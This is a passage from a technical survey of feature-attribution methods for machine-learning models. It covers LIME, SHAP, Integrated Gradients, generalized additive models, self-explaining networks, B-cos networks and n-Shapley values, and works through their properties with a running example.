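- A neighbourhood, which is a distribution Z of random perturbations ξ. Adding ξ to the input x, or multiplying x by it, gives a perturbed input x_ξ.
- A class G of simple models, here the linear ones.
- A loss ℓ, which measures how badly a simple model g matches f at x_ξ.

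The explanation is the simple model with the lowest average loss:

g* = argmin_{g∈G} E_{ξ∼Z}[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)]

The loss must be valid, meaning that its average is zero exactly when f and g agree on every perturbed input.

Gradient methods arise from a loss that compares the gradients of f and g instead of their values, ‖∇f(x_ξ) − ∇g(ξ)‖², where both gradients are taken with respect to ξ. Let x_ξ = x + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise, and let g(ξ) = w1ξ1 + ... + wdξd. The gradient of g is then w everywhere, so the average loss is E‖∇f(x + ξ) − w‖². The mean of a random vector is the fixed vector with the smallest average squared distance to it, so the loss is minimized by w = E[∇f(x + ξ)]. This is SmoothGrad, and it approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks.

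Squared error gives the same w when the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², because E[ξi·f(x + ξ)] = σ²·E[∂i f(x + ξ)] by Stein's lemma. This version is called C-LIME.

For Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, ξ multiplies the input instead, and the factor xi comes from the chain rule. All entries of ξ must equal the same random number t. If they were drawn independently, the attributions for x1·x2² at (1, 1) would be (1/3, 1/2) instead of (1/3, 2/3). They would not be complete, because they would sum to 5/6 rather than 1.

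Removal methods use masks. For Occlusion, each mask ξ has a single 1, in position i, so g(ξ) = wi. The target is the drop in output when feature i is set to zero. Each mask involves only one coefficient, so the squared error is zero when wi equals that drop. Because g is fitted to the drop rather than to f itself, the loss meets the definition of a valid loss only loosely.

| Method | Perturbed inputs | Loss | Running example |
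|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x plus vanishing Gaussian noise | Gradient matching | (3, 2) |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching | (3, 2) |
| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise | Squared error | (3, 2) |
| Gradient times input | t·x, with t close to 1 | Gradient matching | (3, 2) |
| Integrated Gradients | t·x, with t uniform on [0, 1] | Gradient matching | (2, 1) |
| Occlusion | x with one feature at zero | Squared error | (3, 2) |
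| KernelSHAP | x under random masks, Shapley weights | Squared error | (2, 1) |
| LIME | x under random masks, exponential weights | Squared error | (2, 1) to (3, 2) |

The definition uses only the values and slopes of f, so every method that fits it is implementation invariant. DeepLIFT is not, so it does not fit. Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a hidden layer by their gradients to form a coarse heatmap, does not fit either. Han and colleagues group it with guided backpropagation as a method whose output can be independent of the model, but a simpler reason is that two networks with the same outputs can have different hidden layers. Methods that report only the size of the gradient fail because their loss is not valid. For f(x) = −x they return 1, when the correct coefficient is −1.

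### LIME and its limit coefficients

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016, with function approximation as its motivation. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the steps for an image:

1. Split the image into d patches of similar colour, called superpixels.
2. Make new images, 1,000 by default, by switching each superpixel off with probability 1/2. A superpixel that is off takes its own mean colour, or a colour the user has chosen.
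3. Run the model on every new image.
4. Fit a linear formula to the outputs, with one 0-or-1 variable zj per superpixel. An image with s superpixels off has weight exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))²/(2ν²)), where the bandwidth ν is 0.25 by default.

The user usually sees the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

As the number of new images grows, the coefficients settle on limits that depend only on the model, the image and the settings. Garreau and Mardaoui derive these limits for any bounded f and show that they are linear in f. For a large bandwidth, where all masks count equally, the limit is

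βj = E[f | zj = 1] − E[f | zj = 0],

the average output with superpixel j on minus the average with it off. Game theorists call this the Banzhaf value. It weights all subsets equally, while the Shapley value gives each subset size the same total weight.

LIME and Shapley values differ for a detector that outputs 1 when every pixel of some shape is bright. If the shape lies in one superpixel, LIME gives that superpixel 1. If the shape spans p superpixels and "off" means black, LIME gives each about 1/2^(p−1). Five superpixels would therefore get about 1/16 each, for a total of about 5/16, while their Shapley values would be 1/5 each. The importance LIME assigns decreases as the segmentation divides the shape more finely.

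The bandwidth also affects LIME's coefficients. If the two features of the running example are superpixels, with zero as the "off" value, LIME with equal weights returns (2, 1). At the default bandwidth, the mask with everything off has a weight of only 0.0003, so it barely affects the fit, which passes close to the other three corners. The coefficients are then about 3 − 0 = 3 and 3 − 1 = 2, as in Occlusion. With dozens of superpixels the effect is weaker, because nearly all random masks switch off about half of them. In other versions of LIME, the bandwidth can still change a coefficient's sign. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), the coefficient of the word "came" is negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, though the default there is 25.

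For a linear image model with pixel weights λu, the bandwidth drops out:

βj = Σ_{u in superpixel j} λu·(xu − x̄u),

where x̄u is the replacement value. With black as the replacement, this is the superpixel's contribution to the output. With the default mean colour, a superpixel over which λu is constant gets exactly zero, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The model may depend heavily on the brightness of that patch, and LIME will not show it.

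The linear formula also connects LIME with Integrated Gradients. If f is replaced by the linear function whose slopes are f's average slopes between the replacement image and the original, each LIME coefficient becomes the sum of Integrated Gradients over a superpixel. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the top five superpixels from the two methods, measuring overlap as the number in both lists divided by the number in either. On small images, the overlap fell from 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer to 0.71 for one with 12. For three large networks on ordinary photographs, it was 0.35 to 0.43, or two to three shared superpixels out of five. Random choice would give 0.05. The connection fails for random forests, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

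It is less clear how many samples LIME needs. The proven guarantee requires a number proportional to d⁷ and to e^(4/ν²), which is about 6·10²⁷ at the default bandwidth. *GLIME* (2023) gives a similar guarantee, in which the required number grows exponentially with d. Both are sufficient conditions and very pessimistic. In simulations with 1,000 samples, the coefficients were already close to their predicted limits.

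On tabular data, LIME divides the range of each feature into bins, four by default, and sets zj = 1 when a sampled point falls in the same bin as x. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derive the limits of LIME's coefficients for linear models, using Gaussian samples that are weighted less the further they lie from x. Each coefficient is the feature's slope multiplied by the difference between two weighted averages of the feature, the one inside x's bin minus the one outside it. When x falls in a feature's lowest bin, the coefficient therefore has the opposite sign from the slope. In their example, f = 10x1 − 10x2, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the slopes are equal in size. Lowering the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 made the second coefficient zero, because the averages inside and outside the bin became equal.

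The sequel, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), extends the limits to general models and the default weights. Binning makes the coefficients differ from the slopes. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME without binning recovers the weights of a linear model, given enough samples.

### No free lunch, and a test for linear models

If f is not in the class G, no explanation from G can fit it everywhere. Let D be the smallest worst-case loss that any member of G achieves over the whole input space. Han and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem: however well an explanation g* from G fits its own neighbourhood, x has another neighbourhood where the loss of g* is at least D at some point. The proof takes the input where g* has its largest loss and uses the line from x to that input as the new neighbourhood. The loss at that input is at least D by the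 definition of D.

For the running example on the unit square, let G contain linear formulas with a constant, and measure the absolute error. The tangent plane at (1, 1), 3x1 + 2x2 − 2, is exact at that point but wrong by 2 at (0, 0). The formula 2x1 + x2 − 1/2 has a maximum error of 1/2 over the square, the smallest of any formula in G, but it is wrong by 1/2 at (1, 1).

The theorem needs almost no assumptions about f, G or the loss. But the second neighbourhood can extend arbitrarily far from x, so the theorem does not show that explanations must conflict close to x. It also gives no information when f belongs to G, since D is then zero.

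Han and colleagues propose a test called model recovery. A method passes if, whenever the model f belongs to the interpretable class G, some noise distribution of the method's type makes the explanation g* equal to f. On a linear model, methods that add continuous noise return the weights wi and pass, while methods that scale or mask the input return wi·xi and fail. They therefore recommend gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME for continuous features and mask methods for binary ones. They consider none of the eight methods suitable for discrete features with more than two values.

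The failure comes partly from the choice of coordinates. For f = 3x1 − x2 at (1, 4), the coefficients (3, −4) also give an exact model of f if its inputs are masks. Replacing g(ξ) with g(x_ξ) in the loss fixes the failure, as the paper notes, but Integrated Gradients then loses the factor xi and therefore completeness. The test thus favours slopes over contributions, which measure something different. More seriously, masks may miss variation altogether. The function sin(πx) is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, so at x = 1 no binary mask can reveal that it varies.

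The paper's experiments use two tabular datasets, one on life expectancy by country (20 features) and one on home-equity credit (24 features), with explanations for 100 test inputs. Standard implementations of seven methods gave nearly the same attributions as their approximations, and on linear regression the methods recovered wi or wi·xi as predicted. Both results mostly confirm the algebra. The researchers also perturbed the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how little the prediction changed. Mask methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when the perturbation set features to zero, while Gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added Gaussian noise. A benchmark that uses one kind of perturbation therefore favours the methods built on that kind.

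### Are Shapley values local?

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, object that Shapley values do not approximate f locally, because they do not depend on how f behaves near x. In the running example, adding 100·x1·(1 − x1) to F changes no corner value, so the Shapley values with baseline (0, 0) stay at (2, 1), but the gradient at (1, 1) changes from (3, 2) to (−97, 2).

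KernelSHAP approximates f over masked versions of x, and the regression behind it is exact. The framework requires f and g to take the same inputs, a condition that *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) repeats. KernelSHAP meets this condition if we replace f with the value function v, which takes a mask as input. "Local" then describes inputs that are constructed from x but need not be close to it.

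Even among masks, Shapley weighting does not favour those that leave x almost intact, since it gives very small subsets as much weight as very large ones. LIME does give more weight to nearly complete masks, which is why its default bandwidth moved the running example towards (3, 2). Bordt and von Luxburg are therefore right that Shapley values are not local in the usual sense, but they are still an approximation.

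### Attribution as an integral

Taimeskhanov and Garreau start from functions simple enough that the attribution seems obvious. With two features between 0 and 1, one such function is 1 inside the rectangle a < x1 ≤ b, c < x2 ≤ d and 0 elsewhere. Feature 1 gets an attribution of d − c if x1 lies between a and b, and 0 otherwise. Feature 2 gets b − a if x2 lies between c and d, and 0 otherwise. The scaling reflects how restrictive each condition is. If the rectangle spans nearly the whole range of x2, almost any x2 satisfies the second condition, so most of the credit goes to feature 1.

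A fine grid of rectangles, each with a constant height, approximates any continuous f. Linearity lets one add up the attributions of the rectangles, and as the grid becomes finer the sums approach

φ1 = ∫₀¹ f(x1, y) dy and φ2 = ∫₀¹ f(y, x2) dy.

These are the values of partial dependence plots with uniform data. For the running example at (1, 1), they are (2, 1.5), the values of {1} and {2} under marginal removal. They sum to 3.5, but completeness with baseline (0, 0) requires 3. The dummy property also fails, since f(x1, x2) = x1 ignores feature 2 but gets (1, 0.5) at the same point.

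Other choices for the rectangles lead to other integrals. The general theorem concerns attributions that are linear in the model and continuous, meaning that if a sequence of models approaches f uniformly, their attributions approach those of f. For continuous models on [0, 1]^d, every such attribution has the form

φj(f, x) = ∫ f(y) dμj,x(y),

with exactly one signed measure μj,x for each feature and input. A signed measure assigns a positive or negative weight to each region of the input space. The result is an application of the Riesz–Markov theorem from functional analysis. *GRALIS* (2026) proves a counterpart for Hilbert spaces, also without assuming completeness.

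For the Shapley value of feature 1 in the running example, the measure puts +1/2 on (1, 0) and (1, 1) and −1/2 on (0, 0) and (0, 1). The integral is (1 + 3 − 0 − 0)/2 = 2. The measure for feature 2 swaps the signs at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two measures sum to +1 at the input and −1 at the baseline, as completeness requires. The rectangle construction cannot meet this condition, because its two measures have a total weight of 2, not 0.

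Continuity is the more restrictive assumption. The function sin(n²(x1 − x2))/n approaches zero everywhere as n grows, but its slope in x1 is n on the line x1 = x2. Its gradient and its Integrated Gradients attributions at (1, 1) therefore grow without limit. Neither method is continuous, so neither is an integral of this kind. SmoothGrad is such an integral, at least if the noise may leave the unit cube, because Stein's lemma rewrites its average gradient as a weighted average of f's values.

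A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions, so if the measure is positive, the attribution is a sum over those regions. Each term is the region's weight times the network's linear formula for that region, evaluated at the region's centre of mass. A decision tree is constant on boxes, and the attribution's linearity is enough to give a similar sum over them. The theorem does not determine which measures to choose, though, and that choice determines the explanation.

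### Gradient times input plus a remainder

Taimeskhanov and Garreau arrived at this framework because they think the usual axioms leave too little freedom. Suppose a method satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity, and f has continuous second derivatives. Pick any point x0 and write f as its tangent plane at x0 plus a remainder R. The tangent plane is a linear model, whose attributions the three axioms fix. Linearity then gives

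φi(f) = ∂i f(x0)·(xi − x′i) + φi(R).

With x0 = x and a zero baseline, the first term is gradient times input.

The bound on the second term assumes that changing a model by at most δ everywhere moves its attribution vector a distance of at most L·δ. Let M be the largest curvature of f, measured by its second derivatives. On the unit cube, |R| is at most M·d/2, so the attribution vector of R has length at most L·M·d/2.

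In the running example, R = 2(1 − x1)(1 − x2), which is 2 at (0, 0) and 0 at the other corners. Its Shapley values are (−1, −1), and adding them to (3, 2) gives (2, 1). Since M = 2 and L = 2, the bound is 4, while the length of (−1, −1) is about 1.4.

The assumption about L excludes Integrated Gradients, as the sine example shows, but a direct argument still bounds the gap between Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. The gradient changes at a rate of at most M along the straight path, so on the unit cube the gap has length at most M·‖x − x′‖/2. In the running example this bound is √2, exactly the length of (−1, −1). For ReLU networks, Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest smoothing the kinks and letting the smoothing shrink, but M then grows without limit and the bound becomes useless.

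They conclude that methods obeying the axioms may inherit the faults of gradient times input, such as heatmaps that mostly trace edges. They also show that the axioms are hard to modify. Completeness without a baseline contradicts dummy, because a constant function c would need attributions that are all zero and sum to c. A local version of dummy, which gives zero to any feature that has no effect near x, contradicts completeness whenever f is flat around x but f(x) differs from the baseline value.

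These arguments make a weak case against completeness. The bound forces methods to give similar attributions only when f is nearly linear, and in that case they should agree. On x1·x2², the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both satisfy the axioms but still disagree. The contradictions come from altered versions of the axioms, not the originals. Dropping completeness and dummy also has a drawback, since the rectangle construction credits a feature that the model ignores.

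## Additive and self-explaining models

To apply the theorems about approximation and integration, the user must choose a neighbourhood or a measure. A designer can avoid that choice by building a model whose predictions are already short sums of readable parts. Additive models limit how many features each part can depend on. Self-explaining neural networks keep the form of a linear model but let its coefficients change with the input. This lets them represent far more functions, but with far weaker guarantees.

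### Curves that add up to the prediction

An additive model of order n is a sum of terms that involve at most n features each. Bordt and von Luxburg write it as

f(x) = Σ_{|S| ≤ n} f_S(x_S).

When n = 1, this is the classical generalized additive model (GAM), f(x) = f0 + f1(x1) + ... + fd(xd). In a classifier, the sum is usually the log-odds, which a fixed function converts into a probability.

Each fi is a function of one number, so one can plot it as a curve. The curves count as an explanation because the model predicts by adding one height from each curve, and a reader can do the same sum to get the exact prediction. The same curves apply to every input, so an expert can check them before the model is used on anyone. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) mentions a GAM fitted to medical records in which asthma lowered the predicted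 risk of dying from pneumonia, a pattern a doctor would want to investigate.

Only the order n restricts an additive model, since every function is an additive model when n = d. A model of order 1 has no joint dividends. The running example F has a joint dividend of 2, so its order is 2. With independent uniform features, the best approximation of order 1 to F is 2·x1 + x2 − 1/2, which leaves out only the interaction, a sixteenth of the variance. Models of order 2 still count as readable because a heatmap can show a function of two features.

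### How a pair term makes the curves ambiguous

In a model of order 1, the only freedom is to move a constant from one curve to another, and centring each curve removes it. A pair term allows much more, because any part of a curve can move into it. Lengerich and colleagues rewrite a product model with two arbitrary numbers α and β. For the running example, their formula becomes

F = −2αβ + (1 + 2β)·x1 + 2α·x2 + 2·(x1 − α)·(x2 − β).

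Every choice of α and β gives the same predictions, but the curves differ:

| α, β | Curve of feature 1 | Curve of feature 2 | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | x1 | 0 | 2·x1·x2 |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 2·x1 | x2 | 2·(x1 − 1/2)·(x2 − 1/2) |
| 0, −1/2 | 0 | 0 | 2·x1·(x2 + 1/2) |
| 0, −1 | −x1 | 0 | 2·x1·(x2 + 1) |

In the last row, the curve for feature 1 slopes downwards, although raising x1 never lowers F on the unit square. Someone who looked only at that curve would get the direction of the effect wrong.

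The same happens with yes-or-no features. The function "x1 or x2" can be written as two flat curves plus a table for OR, or as x1 + x2 minus a table for AND. The first version seems to have no individual effects, and the second seems to have a negative interaction. Removing the individual effects from both tables leaves the same exclusive-or pattern, with opposite signs.

Purification fixes a convention. It moves as much as possible out of the pair terms and into the curves, until every row and column of every pair term averages to zero over the data. The result is the functional ANOVA decomposition. Lengerich and colleagues compute it exactly for models built from trees, whose pair terms are tables. Take the pair term 2·x1·x2 on the four corners, all equally likely:

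1. The row for x1 = 0 is (0, 0) and the row for x1 = 1 is (0, 2). Their means are 0 and 1.
2. Subtracting the means leaves (0, 0) and (−1, 1). The curve of feature 1 gains 0 at x1 = 0 and 1 at x1 = 1.
3. The column means are now −1/2 and 1/2. Subtracting them leaves (1/2, −1/2) and (−1/2, 1/2), and the curve of feature 2 gains −1/2 and 1/2.
4. Centring the curve of feature 1, now 0 and 2, moves its mean of 1 into the constant.

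At (1, 1) the parts sum to 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3, as before. A single pass is enough when the weights are equal. Otherwise, subtracting the column means can change the row means, so the algorithm repeats both steps, and the bound on what remains to be moved halves each time.

Purified curves depend on both the data and the model. If the features are independent and x2 averages 0.9 instead of 0.5, the purified slope of feature 1 in the running example is 2.8 instead of 2. Lengerich and colleagues argue for weighting by the true data distribution, which one has to estimate. They also found real models whose curves before purification contradicted the curves after it. Correlated features cause fewer problems here than under conditional removal, because the pair term of a purely additive model stays zero. Enouen and Liu mask features during training so that the model learns purified terms directly,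 without a separate purification step.

### Boosted and neural versions

Modern additive models differ mainly in how they learn the curves. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) builds them from many small decision trees. Neural additive models train one small network per feature, and NODE-GAM uses trees trained by gradient descent. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) compares several of these models on six datasets, three of which are shown in the table. The first two columns give the prediction error, and the third gives the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

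| Model | Bicycle rentals (lower is better) | California house prices (lower is better) | Diabetes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 141.9 | 0.728 | 0.825 |
| EBM, order 1 | 99.8 | 0.550 | 0.829 |
| EBM, order 2 | 49.4 | 0.462 | 0.831 |
| NODE-GAM, order 1 | 100.2 | 0.597 | 0.829 |
| NODE-GAM, order 2 | 57.6 | 0.538 | 0.832 |
| BAM, 15 simple pair terms | 66.0 | 0.589 | 0.824 |

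Pair terms halve EBM's error on the bicycle rental data, where the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. On the diabetes data they barely help, and even logistic regression performs almost as well as EBM.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviews published comparisons of the two on real tabular data. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more features, but their lead has narrowed over time, and additive models remained competitive on smaller datasets. Neural networks still lead by a wide margin on images, as Enouen and Liu report for a bird classification task.

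An accurate additive model can still be hard to read. Koike argues that EBM and NODE-GAM learn pair terms with such irregular contours that nobody can check them against domain knowledge. BAM therefore restricts each term to a single smooth hill or valley over two features. For one passenger of the Titanic, a BAM model with three terms adds 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097 to a constant of −0.010. The total gives log-odds of survival of about −1.92, or a probability of 13%, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The restriction lowers accuracy, and on the diabetes data BAM did no better than logistic regression. Training is also sensitive to its starting point, so Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the best fit.

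An additive model also becomes harder to interpret as the number of curves grows, even if each curve is simple. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) includes two datasets with 4,296 and 5,000 features. The most accurate additive models on these datasets selected 500 features, because 50 were too few, and that leaves more curves than a reader is likely to study.

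### Self-explaining neural networks

The general form that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed combines concepts and input-dependent coefficients through an aggregator g. In all their experiments g is a plain sum,

f(x) = θ1(x)·h1(x) + ... + θk(x)·hk(x).

One network computes the concepts h(x) and another, usually larger, computes the coefficients θ(x). When no expert supplies the concepts, h is the first half of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an input and then reconstruct it. A sparsity penalty limits how many concepts are active at once, and the user interprets a concept by looking at the training examples that activate it most.

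A further penalty, weighted by a number λ, is meant to make θ behave like the coefficients of a linear model near each input:

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the concepts with respect to the inputs. If the coefficients were constants, this difference would be zero.

The original experiments used small benchmarks. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty. On COMPAS, the model reached 82.02% accuracy, against 78.54% for logistic regression. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured stability as the largest change in θ relative to a nearby change in h, and their model was far more stable than LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods. They also set individual coefficients to zero and found that the prediction fell by roughly the amount expected from the coefficients. This result is weak evidence,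 since removing a term from a sum always changes the sum by exactly that term.

Later tests were less favourable. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash, 2019) showed that small changes to an image can greatly change the concepts h(x) while leaving the prediction and θ(x) almost unchanged. The explanation of a 9 could come to resemble that of a 2. The stability condition permits this because it limits how fast θ changes relative to h but does not limit h itself. A second model in the study had constant coefficients, so it met the condition perfectly, but its explanations were just as fragile.

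Aman Hussain, Chris Hoenes, Ivan Bardarov and a fourth student rebuilt the model from scratch in a project described in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They matched the reported accuracy on MNIST and COMPAS, but the stability penalty lowered accuracy by more than the original paper reported, and they struggled to find examples whose explanations made sense. According to *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023), the original version also lacked accuracy on datasets more complex than MNIST.

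### Almost any function has this form

Suppose that the concepts are the features themselves, h(x) = x, so that f(x) = θ(x)·x. The running example then has many possible coefficients, among them:

| θ(x) | Contributions at (1, 1) | Penalty at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + 2·x2, 0) | (3, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 2·x1) | (1, 2) | 2 |
| (1 + x2, x1) | (2, 1) | √2 |

Each row gives F exactly at every input. Adding c·x2 to the first coefficient and subtracting c·x1 from the second turns one row into another, and changes the sum by c·x1·x2 − c·x1·x2 = 0. Starting from the second row, this gives contributions of (1 + c, 2 − c) at (1, 1), or (101, −98) when c = 100. Any two numbers that sum to 3 are therefore a possible and complete explanation of this prediction.

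The stability condition in the definition requires only that, near each input, some constant L bound the change in θ relative to the change in h. When h(x) = x, every θ with continuous derivatives meets this condition, so it doesn't narrow the choice among them.

Because Integrated Gradients is complete, any smooth f with f(0) = 0 is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the average slope of f in that feature along the straight line from zero to x. If θi(x) is this average slope, the contributions θi(x)·xi are the Integrated Gradients attributions. In the running example, this choice gives the third row. Every smooth network, not only the running example, can therefore be written as a self-explaining model whose coefficients come from a post-hoc method, with a constant added if f(0) is not zero.

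Additive models do not have this ambiguity. In a model of order 1 whose curves pass through zero, the coefficient θi(x) = fi(xi)/xi depends only on feature i. Setting all the other features to zero isolates the i-th contribution, so only one choice of such coefficients is possible. Self-explaining networks allow more than one choice because each coefficient may depend on every feature.

### What the gradient penalty demands

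By the product rule, the gradient of Σi θi(x)·hi(x) has two parts. One comes from the concepts changing while the coefficients stay fixed, and this is θ(x)ᵀJ(x). The other comes from the coefficients changing, so the penalty is the size of this second part,

‖Σi hi(x)·∇θi(x)‖.

For a fixed f with h(x) = x, the penalty ranks the possible coefficients. Its smallest possible value at x is |x·∇f(x) − f(x)|/‖x‖. In the running example at (1, 1), this is |5 − 3|/√2 = √2, so no choice of θ makes the penalty zero there. The coefficients in the third row of the table attain this minimum.

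For it to be zero at every x, the coefficients must equal the gradient, and therefore

f(x) = x·∇f(x).

Fix x and let u(t) = f(tx) for t > 0. Then u′(t) = x·∇f(tx) = u(t)/t, so the derivative of u(t)/t is zero and u(t) = t·u(1). This means f(tx) = t·f(x), so doubling the input must double the output. This is Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. The running example does not have this property, since F(2, 2) = 10 and 2·F(1, 1) = 6.

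If f also has a gradient at the origin, then f(x) = f(tx)/t for every t > 0, and the right-hand side approaches ∇f(0)·x as t approaches 0, so f is linear. With h(x) = x, the gradient and stability conditions can therefore both hold exactly everywhere only if f is a linear model. Training encourages the gradient condition only near the data, and λ controls how far the model can depart from it. This helps explain why stronger regularisation tends to reduce accuracy.

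Learned concepts restrict the model less, because h can be arbitrarily non-linear. Constant coefficients then make the penalty zero, but any ordinary classifier with a linear last layer has constant coefficients if we treat its last hidden layer as the concepts.

### ReLU networks pass the test

A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(tx) = t·f(x) for t > 0, because scaling the input scales every neuron by the same factor. Within each of its linear regions, it computes f(x) = w(x)·x, where the vector w(x) is constant and equal to the gradient. Using w(x) as the coefficients θ(x) therefore makes the penalty zero.

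Few people would call such a network easy to understand, partly because its coefficients are constant within a region but jump at the edge, and a large network has a great many edges. For example, the network ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) computes |x1 − x2|. Its contributions are (1.01, −1) at the input (1.01, 1) and (−1, 1.01) at (1, 1.01). The two inputs are almost identical and both outputs are 0.01, but both contributions change sign. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) add in *B-cos Networks* that these linear summaries are accurate for every input but generally not intuitive to humans, and that they typically score poorly on measures of interpretability.

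### B-cos networks

Böhle and colleagues therefore kept the form w(x)·x and changed what training does to w. An ordinary neuron computes w·x. Their replacement scales the weights to length 1, written ŵ, and computes

B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ·x)·|cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1),

where cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. With B = 1 the neuron is linear. With B = 2 and an angle of 60 degrees, the output is a quarter of the input's length instead of half. The output can never exceed that length, and reaches it only when the weights point in the same direction as the input.

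For a given input, each layer is a matrix. Multiplying these matrices gives a single linear map W(x) for the whole network, so the contributions of the inputs sum to the output. Training favours large outputs for the correct class, which also pushes the weights to align with patterns typical of that class. Visualisations of W(x) then resemble parts of the object. Böhle and colleagues also encode each colour value r together with 1 − r, so that black pixels, which would otherwise be zero inputs, can contribute to the output.

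Converted versions of several standard image networks had similar accuracy to the originals on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extends the method to transformers, and *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) applies it to networks that process graphs such as molecules, with a small loss of accuracy. On graphs where the nodes that determine the label are known, the B-cos explanations matched those nodes better than Integrated Gradients did on a conventional network. A model also scores better in this comparison if it has learned the right rule, so the score does not measure the quality of the explanation alone.

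Alignment makes the coefficients easier to read, but they are still one choice among many. At the input (1, 1), a single unit with B = 2 and weights (1, 0) has an output of about 0.71 and contributions of (0.71, 0). Without the second feature the output would be 1, so that feature lowers the output by 0.29 even though its contribution is zero. The gradient gives different contributions, (1.06, −0.35), which also sum to the output because B-cos units, too, scale in proportion to their input.

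### Standard convolutional networks as self-explainable models

The most direct demonstration of how little the form requires is a theorem in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026). It concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common type of image classifier. Such a network computes a feature vector h_r at each of R positions in the image, averages these vectors, and takes the dot product of the average with one weight vector c_j per class. Averaging and taking dot products can trade places:

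((1/R)·Σr h_r)·c_j = (1/R)·Σr (h_r·c_j).

The right-hand side averages the similarity between each position and a prototype c_j, which is how a prototype-based self-explainable model makes predictions. Standard CNN classifiers are therefore also self-explainable by this definition.

Boubekki and Clemmensen then checked whether the prototypes represent their classes. Across three image datasets, the average cosine between a class's weight vector and the images of that class was about 0.5, an angle of roughly 60 degrees. The weight vectors separate the classes but lie far from typical members. Replacing them with cluster centres found by k-means, one per class, raised the cosine to between 0.79 and 0.93. With five or ten centres per class, accuracy barely changed, falling from 79.1% to 78.6% on a dataset of 200 bird species. Prototypes that also use earlier layers gave more detailed maps but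 reduced accuracy on the birds to 52.8%.

### Which conditions do the work

Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, also conclude, for the field as a whole, that computing contributions in a separate part of the network doesn't guarantee meaningful ones. Researchers therefore constrain the coefficients, for example to be close to the gradient, aligned with the input or sparse.

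Stability is useful only if everything the user sees is stable. Zheng and colleagues' results show that stable coefficients help little when the concepts are unstable. Subhash and colleagues nevertheless list a formal measure for this kind of model that covers only the instability of the coefficients.

Sparsity and small size have better support. Q-SENN, by Norrenbrock and colleagues, drops input-dependent coefficients. Each class depends on about five of 50 learned features, and each of these counts either for or against the class, always with the same weight. The stability condition then holds trivially, so readability has to come from the small number of features. With ResNet-50, a standard image network, Q-SENN reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, against 76.1% for the unrestricted model. Making the last layer sparse without retraining the features gave only 58.0%, so the features have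 to adapt to the restriction. When each bird species had a characteristic background in training but not in testing, Q-SENN scored 67.3% and the unrestricted network 39.4%.

Five signs are easy to read, but each belongs to a feature that a deep network computes, and these features get no names during training. Norrenbrock and colleagues match them to words afterwards with CLIP, a model that relates images to text.

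## When post-hoc and intrinsic explanations coincide

An additive model comes with its own explanation, the heights of its curves at the input. A user can also treat the model as a black box and compute its Shapley values. Bordt and von Luxburg proved under which conditions the two explanations are the same. For transformers, the networks behind today's language models, post-hoc methods usually return something different from the attention weights, which look like an intrinsic explanation.

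### n-Shapley values

Ordinary Shapley values cannot reproduce a pair term, because they contain only one number per feature. Bordt and von Luxburg therefore define n-Shapley values, which assign a number to every set of at most n features. At n = 1 they are the ordinary Shapley values. Moving from order n − 1 to order n takes two steps:

1. Each set of exactly n features receives its Shapley interaction index Δ, which extends the pair index described earlier to larger sets.
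2. The number for each smaller set S changes to

Φⁿ(S) = Φⁿ⁻¹(S) + B_(n−|S|)·Σ_K Δ(S ∪ K),

where K runs over all sets of n − |S| features outside S. The B's are the Bernoulli numbers, B1 = −1/2, B2 = 1/6, B3 = 0 and so on. They ensure that at every order the numbers, together with v(∅), sum to the prediction.

At order 2, each feature's value is therefore its Shapley value minus half of every pair index that includes it. In the running example with baseline (0, 0), the Shapley values are (2, 1) and the pair index is 2. The order-2 values are 2 − 1 = 1 for feature 1, 1 − 1 = 0 for feature 2, and 2 for the pair, which equal the dividends.

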